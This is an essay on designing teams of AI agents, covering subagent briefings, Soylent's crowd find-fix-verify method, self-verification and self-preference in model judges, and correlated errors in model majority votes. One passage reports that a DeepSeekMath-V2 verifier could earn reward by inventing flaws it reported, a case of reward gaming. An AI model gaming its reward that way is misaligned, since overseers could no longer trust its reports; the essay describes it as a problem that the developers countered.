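In June 2025, two companies published seemingly conflicting advice about teams of agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a post by its co-founder Walden Yan. The next day, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents that search in parallel and report back.

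Anthropic's lead agent at first gave very short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three had interpreted the instruction reasonably. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. *Anthropic cookbook research agent prompts* shows that the company's published prompts require further details, including background, key questions and suggested places to start. The prompts also forbid the lead agent from delegating the final report.

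On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. The team used many more tokens, so the figure doesn't show how much the briefings contributed.

Yan explains the opposing view in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose a user wants a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies between green pipes. If one agent builds the background and another draws the bird, the background might look like a Mario game and the bird might look like it belongs in a different game. Yan compares this to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

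Yan recommended letting every agent see everything the main agent has seen, including the files it read and the answers it received, but didn't think this was enough. Almost every action involves small, unstated decisions, such as which drawing style to use or how to organize the code. Two agents that start with the same information and work at the same time can therefore still make incompatible choices. For this reason, Yan preferred agents that work one after another, each with the full record of what came before. On a long job that record outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to choose what to keep.

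The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* compares the posts and argues that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. If two subagents read the same web page, one search is wasted, but if two agents write incompatible halves of a game, somebody has to redo one of them. Anthropic advised against using teams of agents where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding as an example. Yan pointed out that coding tools already used subagents to read files.

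Anthropic counted isolating subagents as an advantage, because subagents with separate inputs can investigate independently and are less likely to follow the same early lead. But Yan (2025) saw isolation mainly as a source of lost information.

Cognition has since come closer to Anthropic's position. In Yan's April 2026 follow-up, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", Cognition endorses teams in which one agent does all the writing and the others contribute intelligence. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), after Devin writes code, a separate agent reviews the changes without seeing the user's instructions or the record of how Devin worked. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe.

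Cognition gives two main reasons for withholding context from the reviewer. Models make poorer decisions when their input is very long, and Devin may have accumulated hours of commands and failed attempts. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions can also question a mistake in them, such as a request for an insecure design. Devin then uses its fuller knowledge to decide which reported bugs to fix, since some may be things the user wanted. The results show this arrangement is useful, but Cognition doesn't compare it with a reviewer that has the full record, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from withholding context.

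How much context an agent needs depends on its job. The agent writing the code needs to know what the user wants and what it has already decided, while a reviewer may need little more than the code.

Summaries work best when someone knows in advance which facts will matter. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide, gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while it diagnoses a fault. The full order history would add more than 2,000 tokens to its input. A separate instance can read the history and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens the agent needs. A day of programming is much harder to summarize for whoever continues the work, because a detail that looks trivial may turn out to be the cause of a bug.

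The same guide warns against dividing software work by job title, with one agent to plan, another to write the code and others to test and review it. The tester, for instance, doesn't know why the programmer made a particular choice. In one experiment with such a team, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing the work according to the information each part requires, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. This is a problem for the simplest form of the firm comparison, because an instance with an employee's title still lacks the employee's memory of the project.

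Another solution is to keep the information outside the agents. Anthropic's lead research agent saves its plan to a memory store because the system cuts off any input beyond 200,000 tokens. Microsoft (2026) describes a system in which coordinating agents had to pass conversation history to agents that didn't store it. Its engineers compared three approaches and chose to embed the context.

We don't have a good measure of how much information is lost in these handovers. O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering* cites a study by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, in which 36% of failures came from misalignment between agents. O'Reilly takes this as evidence that agents fail because they can't maintain a shared understanding of what has happened. But the category also includes agents that ignored information they had received, and better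 shared memory would not necessarily prevent those failures.

Even a perfect briefing can go out of date during the work. One agent may discover something that should change what the others are doing, which ZenML lists among the problems Cognition has yet to solve. Devin's coordinating agent can send the others context or corrections mid-task, but only after it learns of the discovery and recognizes that it matters.

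### How memoryless crowd workers really were

Many crowd workers knew each other, although requesters saw them as separate strangers. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk and three other platforms between 2013 and 2015, using 1,364 survey responses and 118 interviews in India. Workers helped each other open accounts and avoid scams, shared news of well-paid tasks and reliable requesters, and sometimes did tasks together. Most of this happened by phone, on forums and Facebook, or in person, where requesters could not see it.

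*Taking A HIT* (2016) found something similar in 437 comments workers had posted about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement. A requester could reject finished work and refuse to pay for it, sometimes because the instructions had been unclear. Workers protected themselves by avoiding requesters with a bad record and sharing information with one another.

Gray and colleagues found some of their interviewees through forums and referrals from other workers, so well-connected people are probably overrepresented. The interviews are still good evidence that the collaboration existed, but not of how common it was.

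People also learn by repeating a task. A worker who labels 200 photographs for one requester soon gets a sense of what the requester wants, while a model instance without memory starts the 200th photograph with the same instructions it had for the first. This suggests that some incomplete crowdsourcing instructions worked because workers filled the gaps from experience or by asking someone on a forum. The same instructions may not be enough for a model.

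Models have their own advantage, the general knowledge they acquire in training. A current model given the words "computer science department" is very unlikely to list furniture. But its training doesn't cover what this particular requester decided yesterday, so an instance probably needs to be told less about the world and more about the project than a crowd worker does.

### A poor briefing and a sufficient one

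Consider again the guide to buying a used bicycle, in which the section on prices had two parts, one for road bikes and one for mountain bikes. A poor briefing for the first part might be:

> Research used bicycle prices.

One instance might report the average price of all used bicycles in the United States. Another might give price ranges for mountain bikes in London. A sufficient briefing would be longer:

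> Find typical asking prices for used road bikes in Chicago, for a one-page guide for adults buying their first used bicycle. Give a low and a high price in dollars for each of three conditions: needs repair, good, and nearly new. "Good" means the bike needs nothing more than new brake pads or a new chain. The section on faults uses the same definition. Use listings from the past three months, from at least two websites, with at least ten listings for each condition. Leave out electric bikes and mountain bikes, which another worker is covering. Return a table with three rows, and a link to every listing you used. If you find fewer than ten listings for a condition, say how many you found and do not estimate the rest.

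Each instruction prevents a wrong guess that a sensible worker could otherwise have made. Several sections depend on the definition of "good", so the orchestrator decides it once and gives it to the workers on all of them. This keeps the sections consistent, as a shared drawing style would have done for the Flappy Bird agents' work. The briefing leaves out the section on theft and any earlier estimates of the prices, which might influence the search. To have a second instance repeat the search as a check, the orchestrator should send it the same briefing without the first instance's table.

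A crowd worker earning 20 cents might not read all of this, so a requester on Mechanical Turk would have had to pay more or divide the task again. This is a very short input for a model. The instruction not to estimate is probably more important for a model, because models tend to invent facts.

The briefing still gives the worker no way to report useful findings that don't fit in a table of prices. For example, the worker might notice in the listings that many of the cheapest bikes have had their serial numbers filed off, which belongs in the section on theft. The orchestrator could ask for anything that might affect the rest of the guide, but it would then have to tell the worker what the rest of the guide is about.

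## Separate workers to find, fix and verify: Soylent

Even a well-briefed worker can do the job badly, and a requester who has to check every result doesn't save much time. Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word, had crowd workers check one another's work instead. Bernstein, Little and colleagues introduced it in *Soylent* (2010) and named its procedure find-fix-verify. When a writer selected text and clicked a button, Soylent posted tasks on Mechanical Turk and brought the edits back into the document. Its features included Shortn, which trimmed wordy paragraphs, and Crowdproof, which corrected spelling, grammar and style.

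### Workers who did too little or too much

The team's rule of thumb was that about 30% of the raw results were poor on open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers, such as rewording a sentence. The rule came from experience with 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks, and it was fairly accurate in the team's later tests. When workers carried out written requests such as changing a story from the past tense to the present, about 29% of the results contained a mistake. The tasks were all editing work at a few cents each, so the figure may not hold for other jobs or prices.

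Bernstein and colleagues describe two types of worker behind the poor results. The *Lazy Turker* does as little as possible to get paid. One such worker was given an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men* to proofread and corrected only a single letter, in the word "comradeship". It was the only misspelled word, so the worker's browser had probably underlined it.

The *Eager Beaver* does too much. One worker, asked to reword a phrase, replaced the adjective "dominant" with ten alternatives in a row, which left the sentence ungrammatical. Others added comments or reformatted paragraphs, and the writer had to clean up the result. Workers also introduced errors. One shortened the title of the novel *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice*, and another called it a movie.

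The team thought both types of worker wanted to show the requester they had done something. An instruction to proofread a paragraph doesn't specify how much work is enough, so one worker stops after making one visible change and another keeps going.

### How find-fix-verify works

Shortn handled each paragraph in three stages. In the find stage, ten workers each marked at least one passage that could be shorter. The software kept any passage that at least 20% of them, or two people, had marked. In a blog post about magazine publishers, for example, workers marked the phrase "are going to have to".

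In the fix stage, five workers saw the passage highlighted and rewrote it. They could read the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences containing the passage. They also voted on whether to delete the passage.

Five new workers then verified the rewrites, which appeared in random order with the changes marked. The software barred anyone who had written a rewrite from voting on that paragraph. Each voter had to choose at least one rewrite with serious errors of language or style, and at least one that changed the meaning. The software removed rewrites that a majority had flagged. As the writer moved a slider in Word to set the length, the software chose the combination of remaining rewrites that fitted it best.

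If the same worker had found and fixed a problem, a Lazy Turker would have picked the easiest one every time, leaving the harder ones unfixed. Workers in the fix stage couldn't choose their passage. An Eager Beaver could also do less damage, because they couldn't edit most of the paragraph. Having workers fix the same passage also made their results comparable. If five people each edit a whole paragraph, software can't easily tell which of their edits address the same problem.

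Because the voters were separate from the fixers, no one could vote for their own rewrite. In a later version of the paper, which appeared with a commentary by Kittur (2015), the team describes this as putting workers in "productive tension" with one another. They also acknowledge that find-fix-verify makes it hard for any one worker to make a large change, even a skilled editor who sees that a paragraph needs reorganizing.

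### What the voters caught and missed

The team ran Shortn on five texts, from a blog post to dense technical writing, and it cut them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Each paragraph cost an average of $1.41, with 55 cents for finding passages, 48 cents for rewriting them and 38 cents for voting. Workers typically spent just under two minutes working, but the writer waited about 18 minutes for people to accept the tasks.

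The team then judged the grammar of all 126 suggested rewrites. The table shows what the voters did with them.

| | Voters kept | Voters removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 92 | 34 | 126 |

The voters removed about half of the ungrammatical rewrites, along with 15 good ones. Counting the ungrammatical rewrites they kept, they made 33 wrong decisions out of 126, or 26%. (The paper gives the total as 137 in this calculation, but that must be a slip because its percentage matches 126.) Keeping every rewrite would have meant 37 wrong decisions, or 29%, so the vote barely helped by this measure.

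The count makes the voters look slightly worse than they were. A writer who loses one good rewrite may still have several others, but a bad one that gets through can end up in the document. The share of grammatical rewrites rose from 71% before the vote to 80% among those that reached the writer. The labels cover only grammar, but voters also had to remove rewrites that changed the meaning, so some of the 15 may have been right to remove. But the instructions made every voter flag something, even in a list without errors, so voters may have removed some good rewrites.

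Verification worked much better in Crowdproof. The five test texts contained 49 errors, and Crowdproof caught 33 of them. Workers suggested 62 corrections, of which 28 were ungrammatical, so choosing at random would have gone wrong almost half the time. The voters' choices fixed 29 of the 33 caught errors, or 88%. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at checking than at writing. That seems right, but Crowdproof's voters also had an easier job than Shortn's. They chose the best correction from a list, which works as long as the list contains a good one and they recognize it.

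Crowdproof failed to fix 20 errors. Sixteen were in passages that too few workers had marked in the find stage, so they never went to a vote. The other four were each in a passage with a more obvious error, and the fixers corrected only that one.

The most instructive failure came from the technical text. One sentence described two parts of a key used to look up data, giving each part a description followed by a short name in parentheses. One worker cut the name from the first half. Another worker, who was handling the second half as a separate passage, cut the description and kept the name. Each cut made sense on its own, but the two halves of the sentence no longer matched. The voters judged the passages separately, so nobody was responsible for reading the whole sentence with both edits in place. Kittur calls it an important limitation that the method works less well when an edit in one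 place requires a change in another.

A final reader could have caught the mismatch, and a language model can reread a whole paragraph very cheaply. It's less clear whether a model would judge another copy's writing well. Soylent's workers were different people, so it could easily stop them from judging their own rewrites. An orchestrator can send a rewrite to a new instance, but that instance has the same weights as the one that wrote it. Researchers have since rebuilt Soylent with a language model in place of the workers, so the problem is practical.

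### Whether models judge better than they produce

Verification is most useful when judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish several reasons why judging might be easier. Some problems, such as Sudoku puzzles, take far more computation to solve than to check. People often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. Many readers can tell good prose from bad without being able to write well themselves.

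Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could give it. When the training moved on to other subjects, they lost the ability to give the answer before they lost the ability to recognize it. A model can therefore be useful for checking facts it has only partly learned.

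When the researchers changed an answer and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both versions as correct when asked to check them. A checker like this could also approve an out-of-date answer, such as last year's price or the name of a former chief executive.

In mathematics, too, models seem to judge better than they produce. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models solve hard problems and then check their own solutions step by step. The models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have found some of their own mistakes.

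Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves the final answer. Suppose a system keeps requesting new answers until the checker accepts one. The *verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that were right before any checking. If the producer is right with probability *a*, and the checker accepts a fraction *t* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones, then

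gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

Shortn's voters fit this formula quite well. About 71% of the rewrites were grammatical, and the voters kept 83% of those and 49% of the ungrammatical ones, which raised the grammatical share by about 10 points. A checker that accepts too many wrong answers adds little, even if it reliably accepts the right ones. If the voters had kept only a quarter of the ungrammatical rewrites, the gain would have been about 18 points.

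Verification helps less when the checker and the producer share weights. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the producer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking helped more on puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions.

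The gains may be low partly because some models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Such a model may have removed the mistakes it can find by the time it finishes, so a second check by the same model would find few more.

Training can also make a model a better judge of its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language. At first, when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The team then rewarded it for assessing its proofs honestly as well as for writing good ones. In the most demanding tests, the finished model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, assessed each one 64 times, and used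 the criticisms to write better proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

Shao and colleagues faced a kind of Eager Beaver problem. Their verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the low score it deserved while inventing the flaws it reported, so they trained another checker to confirm that those flaws existed. Soylent had no such stage, and nobody reviewed the voters' reasons for removing the 15 grammatical rewrites.

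### Whether models favor their own work

A checker that shares the producer's weights may share its preferences. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, the comparison controls for answer quality.

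All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the list of grading criteria made almost no difference. Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the author's name is a weak substitute for Soylent's ban on workers judging their own rewrites. The study doesn't show which judges were right, because a review by physicians was still incomplete.

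Judging whether a program passes a test leaves no room for taste, unlike judging a medical answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict whether programs would pass particular tests, and measured how often each judge wrongly reported a pass on tests the programs had failed. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs as with those of unrelated models. This was an extreme case, as the ratio was below two for nine of the twelve judges and slightly below one for two of those nine. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably made very few such mistakes with other models' programs, which would inflate its ratio.

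A model that misread a problem when it wrote the program may well misread it the same way as a judge, so these results don't have to mean that a model recognizes and favors its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating the experiments of four earlier studies with an extra control. Where a judge had preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often preferred that answer too. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

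The judges in that study were mostly older and smaller than the ones Ansari and colleagues used, so the proportion may be different now. In one set of experiments, the remaining bias grew with model size, from close to zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models to about 12 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) at least partly supports the more charitable reading. Strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were better, and harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

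*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign that models from two families favored their own family when grading answers against a detailed rubric. But the study had only one model from each family, and Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with criteria that a program could check, so a rubric is at best a partial remedy.

Favoritism and shared misunderstanding can both let a bad answer through, and the difference hardly matters to a designer except in choosing a remedy. If the checker misunderstands the problem in the same way as the producer, it needs different knowledge, which hiding the answer's author won't provide. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference, but didn't eliminate it, by taking a majority vote among five models from different families.

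### A fresh copy or a different model

Starting a new instance is the easiest way to get a second reader, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that it should help. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in this way 41.4% of the time, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' failures by 89.3%.

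The models evidently knew enough to correct these errors, but something about continuing their own text stopped them. Some of the test errors were ones a model had already made and failed to correct, which guaranteed a score of zero for catching them in its own output. Even so, the effect of "Wait" is hard to explain if the models lacked the knowledge.

A fresh instance seems to have only a small advantage in practice, although it should avoid the problem because it receives the work as if it came from someone else. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and scripts for talks). Claude then reviewed the work, either in the session that had produced it or in a new one, and three models from other companies also reviewed it. The main score combined the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share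 of its findings that matched a planted error.

A fresh Claude scored 28.6%, barely above the 27.1% it scored in the original session. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored only 24.0%, so a different model isn't always a better reviewer. The clearest drop came from a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier report on the same material, concludes only that a second review works better in a fresh session, but doesn't clearly beat a single review.

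Pairs of reviews from different models found more errors than pairs from the same model. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair beat two reviews by GPT-5.4 by only about four points, which could easily be chance, so part of the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The scoring was also rough, because a program matched the findings to the planted errors by line number and Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but the pattern agrees with what Lu and colleagues found across model families.

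A fresh reviewer, like the one Cognition uses, also has less information. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) measures the effect of this on 47 software designs, each missing three decisions settled in the earlier conversation. A fresh reviewer given the conversation recovered roughly one more missing decision per design than a reviewer without it. Both were about equally good at finding defects visible in the design itself. A reviewer without the conversation can judge whether a design makes sense on its own, but it can't know what somebody agreed to and then left out.

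The same study compared a single fresh review with a multi-stage procedure, which took five times as much machine time and didn't find more of the defects.

### When a program can do the checking

Much of the worry about shared weights disappears if the checker isn't a model. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. Writing style and confident explanations don't affect the result of either check. Soylent's workers seldom had anything like this, because no program of the time could check whether a shortened sentence still meant the same thing.

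Word's grammar checker and the crowd tended to catch different errors, so it was worth using both. The checker flagged 13 of Shortn's 37 ungrammatical rewrites, and together with the voters it caught 24. In the Crowdproof test, the checker alone found 15 of the 49 errors, and together with the crowd it found 40.

Where a good test exists, there's little reason to ask a model for its opinion. When Pombal and colleagues had model judges predict test results, the judges were right between 46% and 97% of the time. Running the test settles the question, and usually takes only a moment and very little compute. This gives model instances an important advantage over crowd workers in programming and mathematics, because an orchestrator can reject bad work without trusting any instance's judgment.

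But a test checks only what its author thought of. If an instance misunderstands a request and writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass every test. Anthropic's advice to have the same agent write a feature and its tests avoids a handover but carries this risk. A proof checker has a similar limit. It confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant.

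Most writing and research falls somewhere in between. For the guide to buying a used bicycle, a program can confirm that the price table has three rows and that every link opens, but someone still has to read the listings to find out whether the bikes in the "good" row need more than new brake pads.

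## Asking several workers the same question and combining the answers

When no program can check an answer, a requester can give the same question to several workers and compare their answers. This was cheap on Mechanical Turk, where a fifth opinion on a photograph might cost three cents. Software can simply count how many workers gave each answer, so the requester needs neither a more skilled worker to check them nor a program that can interpret the question. But the method works well only if the workers make different mistakes, and copies of a language model tend to make the same ones.

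### Why majority voting works

Suppose five workers each look at a photograph and say whether it shows a road bike or a mountain bike. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. The majority is right when three, four or five workers are right. There are 10 ways to pick which three are right, so the probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.309. The same reasoning gives 0.360 for exactly four and 0.168 for all five. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

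With 11 such workers the figure is about 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are exactly two options, the voters are equally good, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of five is right just 32% of the time. Something like this happened in Turkomatic, where most voters shared a mistaken preference for detailed plans.

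Now suppose the five workers all give the same answer in half of all cases, perhaps because they all trust the same caption, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, as before. Each worker is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 76.8% of the time (0.5 × 0.700 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.768). Voting now improves on a single worker's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with almost 14 when the workers always judged independently.

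The correlation between any two workers here is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. A formula from sampling theory turns the correlation, *ρ*, into an effective number of voters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated voters. Survey researchers use it because people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. For *n* independent voters who are each right with probability *p*, the variance of the share of correct votes is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlation of *ρ* between voters multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM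 Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows. The effective number is therefore *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For five workers with a correlation of 0.5, it is 5/3, or about 1.7.

If the correlation between voters is *ρ*, the effective number of independent voters never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many people vote. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1, whose votes are about as informative as those of ten independent voters.

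The formula is only a rule of thumb for voting, because a lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better result. Suppose 60% of the photographs are easy, and each worker gets those right 90% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each worker gets those right only 40% of the time. A single worker is still right 70% of the time. The correlation is about 0.29, so the five workers count as 2.3 effective voters, compared with 1.7 in the example with the shared answers. But their majority is right only 72.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% in that example.

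Hiring more workers would make this worse. A very large group would be right about almost every easy photograph and wrong about almost every misleading one, so its accuracy would fall to 60%, lower than one worker's. The workers still judge any single photograph independently, and their answers are correlated only because the same photographs mislead all of them.

### Merging answers and building on them

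Software can count votes only when answers match, and two people almost never write the same outline for an article. Instead, other workers can vote for the best version, or a worker can combine several.

The CrowdForge team tried merging on outlines for an article about the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Twenty workers each wrote an outline. The team then made 20 random sets of three outlines and gave each set to a new worker, who had to combine them into one without adding anything new. Other workers compared original outlines with merged ones and chose the one they thought would lead to a better article. They preferred the merged outline 61% of the time.

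Merging seems to have helped mainly by getting rid of bad outlines. Seven of the 20 original outlines won 35% or less of their comparisons, while no merged outline won less than 35%. Merging would have been useful for the New York article that a single poor outline had spoiled.

The team concluded that merging can work better than simple voting, but the experiment didn't include a vote. If workers agreed completely about which outlines were better, the best of three would beat a random fourth 75% of the time. Real workers disagree, so the figure would be lower, but choosing the best outline by vote might well have matched the 61% for merging. The best merged outline won 90% of its comparisons and the best original won 74%, which hints that merging sometimes produced an outline better than any of its sources. This comparison slightly favors merging, though, because merged outlines were compared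 only with originals, which were weaker on average.

Workers can also improve on each other's answers in turn. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) used three tasks on Mechanical Turk to compare this iterative process with a parallel one, in which everybody works alone.

The first task was to describe a photograph. Six workers wrote descriptions for two cents each, and five rounds of voting picked the best. In the iterative process, each writer started from the best description so far. Over 30 photographs, the iterative descriptions received an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, and the parallel ones 7.4 (p = .04). The iterative descriptions were also longer, averaging 336 characters against 241, and the difference in length was enough to explain the difference in ratings. Workers spent about the same time in both processes,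 so building on earlier text let them cover more for the same effort.

The second task was to name six invented companies. Seeing earlier suggestions raised the average rating slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4, and names from the last worker in each sequence averaged 6.7. But the people working alone produced the best name for four of the six companies. For an online chat company, the first worker in the sequence used the word "chat" in all five suggestions, and so did the next two. The corresponding three people working alone used it in three of their fifteen names.

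In the third task, 16 workers tried to read a badly blurred passage, and the software took the most common guess for each word. The iterative process got 65% of the words right and the parallel process 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but workers in the iterative process settled on a reading that began by inviting the reader to ask about anything they needed. Their other guesses roughly fit that opening, and after 16 workers only 30% of the words were right. Several people who worked alone on the same passage read nearly all of it correctly.

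A worker who leaves an earlier guess in place is effectively voting for it, so by the end of a sequence a wrong word can have a dozen votes that all stem from one person's mistake. A perfect method for picking out correct guesses would have given the parallel process a score of 76% and the iterative one 71%. That difference could also be chance, but it fits the results for company names. Iteration suits a requester who wants a dependable result, while separate work suits one who wants the best possible result and can recognize it. Little and colleagues suggest running several sequences side by side and continuing with the best.

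### How often models make the same mistake

Instances of the same model can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters, and each model made every decision five times. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the errors for the worst-represented group.

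Different models are less alike, but they still share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

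Mistakes do little harm in a vote when they are spread across different wrong answers. If only three of ten voters know the answer and the other seven each choose a different wrong option, the right answer still wins, but it loses if four of those seven choose the same wrong option.

Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best available models may therefore contain the ones whose remaining mistakes are most alike. Some of the agreement must come from the questions, though, because people who write multiple-choice tests include wrong options that look right, and human guessers would choose those more often too.

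*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions some model had the right answer but the vote didn't select it.

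In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent voters a panel of nine models from seven companies was worth. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent voters. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

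All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The first five models supplied 90% of the effective votes, so the other four added little. Giving more weight to the more accurate models, as requesters sometimes did with their more reliable workers, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

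Kohli also gives effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for the human annotators on these tests, roughly twice the figures for the models. This is the most direct evidence here that a crowd of people has more variety than a crowd of models. It probably exaggerates the difference, because the right answer was the one most annotators chose. If the models shared a reasonable interpretation that most annotators didn't choose, it counted as a shared mistake.

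A designer can use the best single model only after finding out which one it is. That requires testing the models on questions with known answers, and the model that does best on those may not do best on the real job. A majority vote at least avoids relying entirely on one model that turns out to be poor.

Requiring more than a bare majority can also be worthwhile. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to estimate how their errors are correlated, then calculated how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Shared mistakes leave some risk of error however large the committee is, but the designer can choose which kind of error to risk by changing the number of votes required.

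Crowd workers are now a less dependable source of variety too, because some of them use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers on a summarizing task used one when nobody had told them not to. The work done with a model was good but more alike. A requester who pays five such workers may therefore get several answers from the same model.

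### What different temperatures, prompts and models change

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more varied, but this may not help much in getting independent votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show why in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of one.

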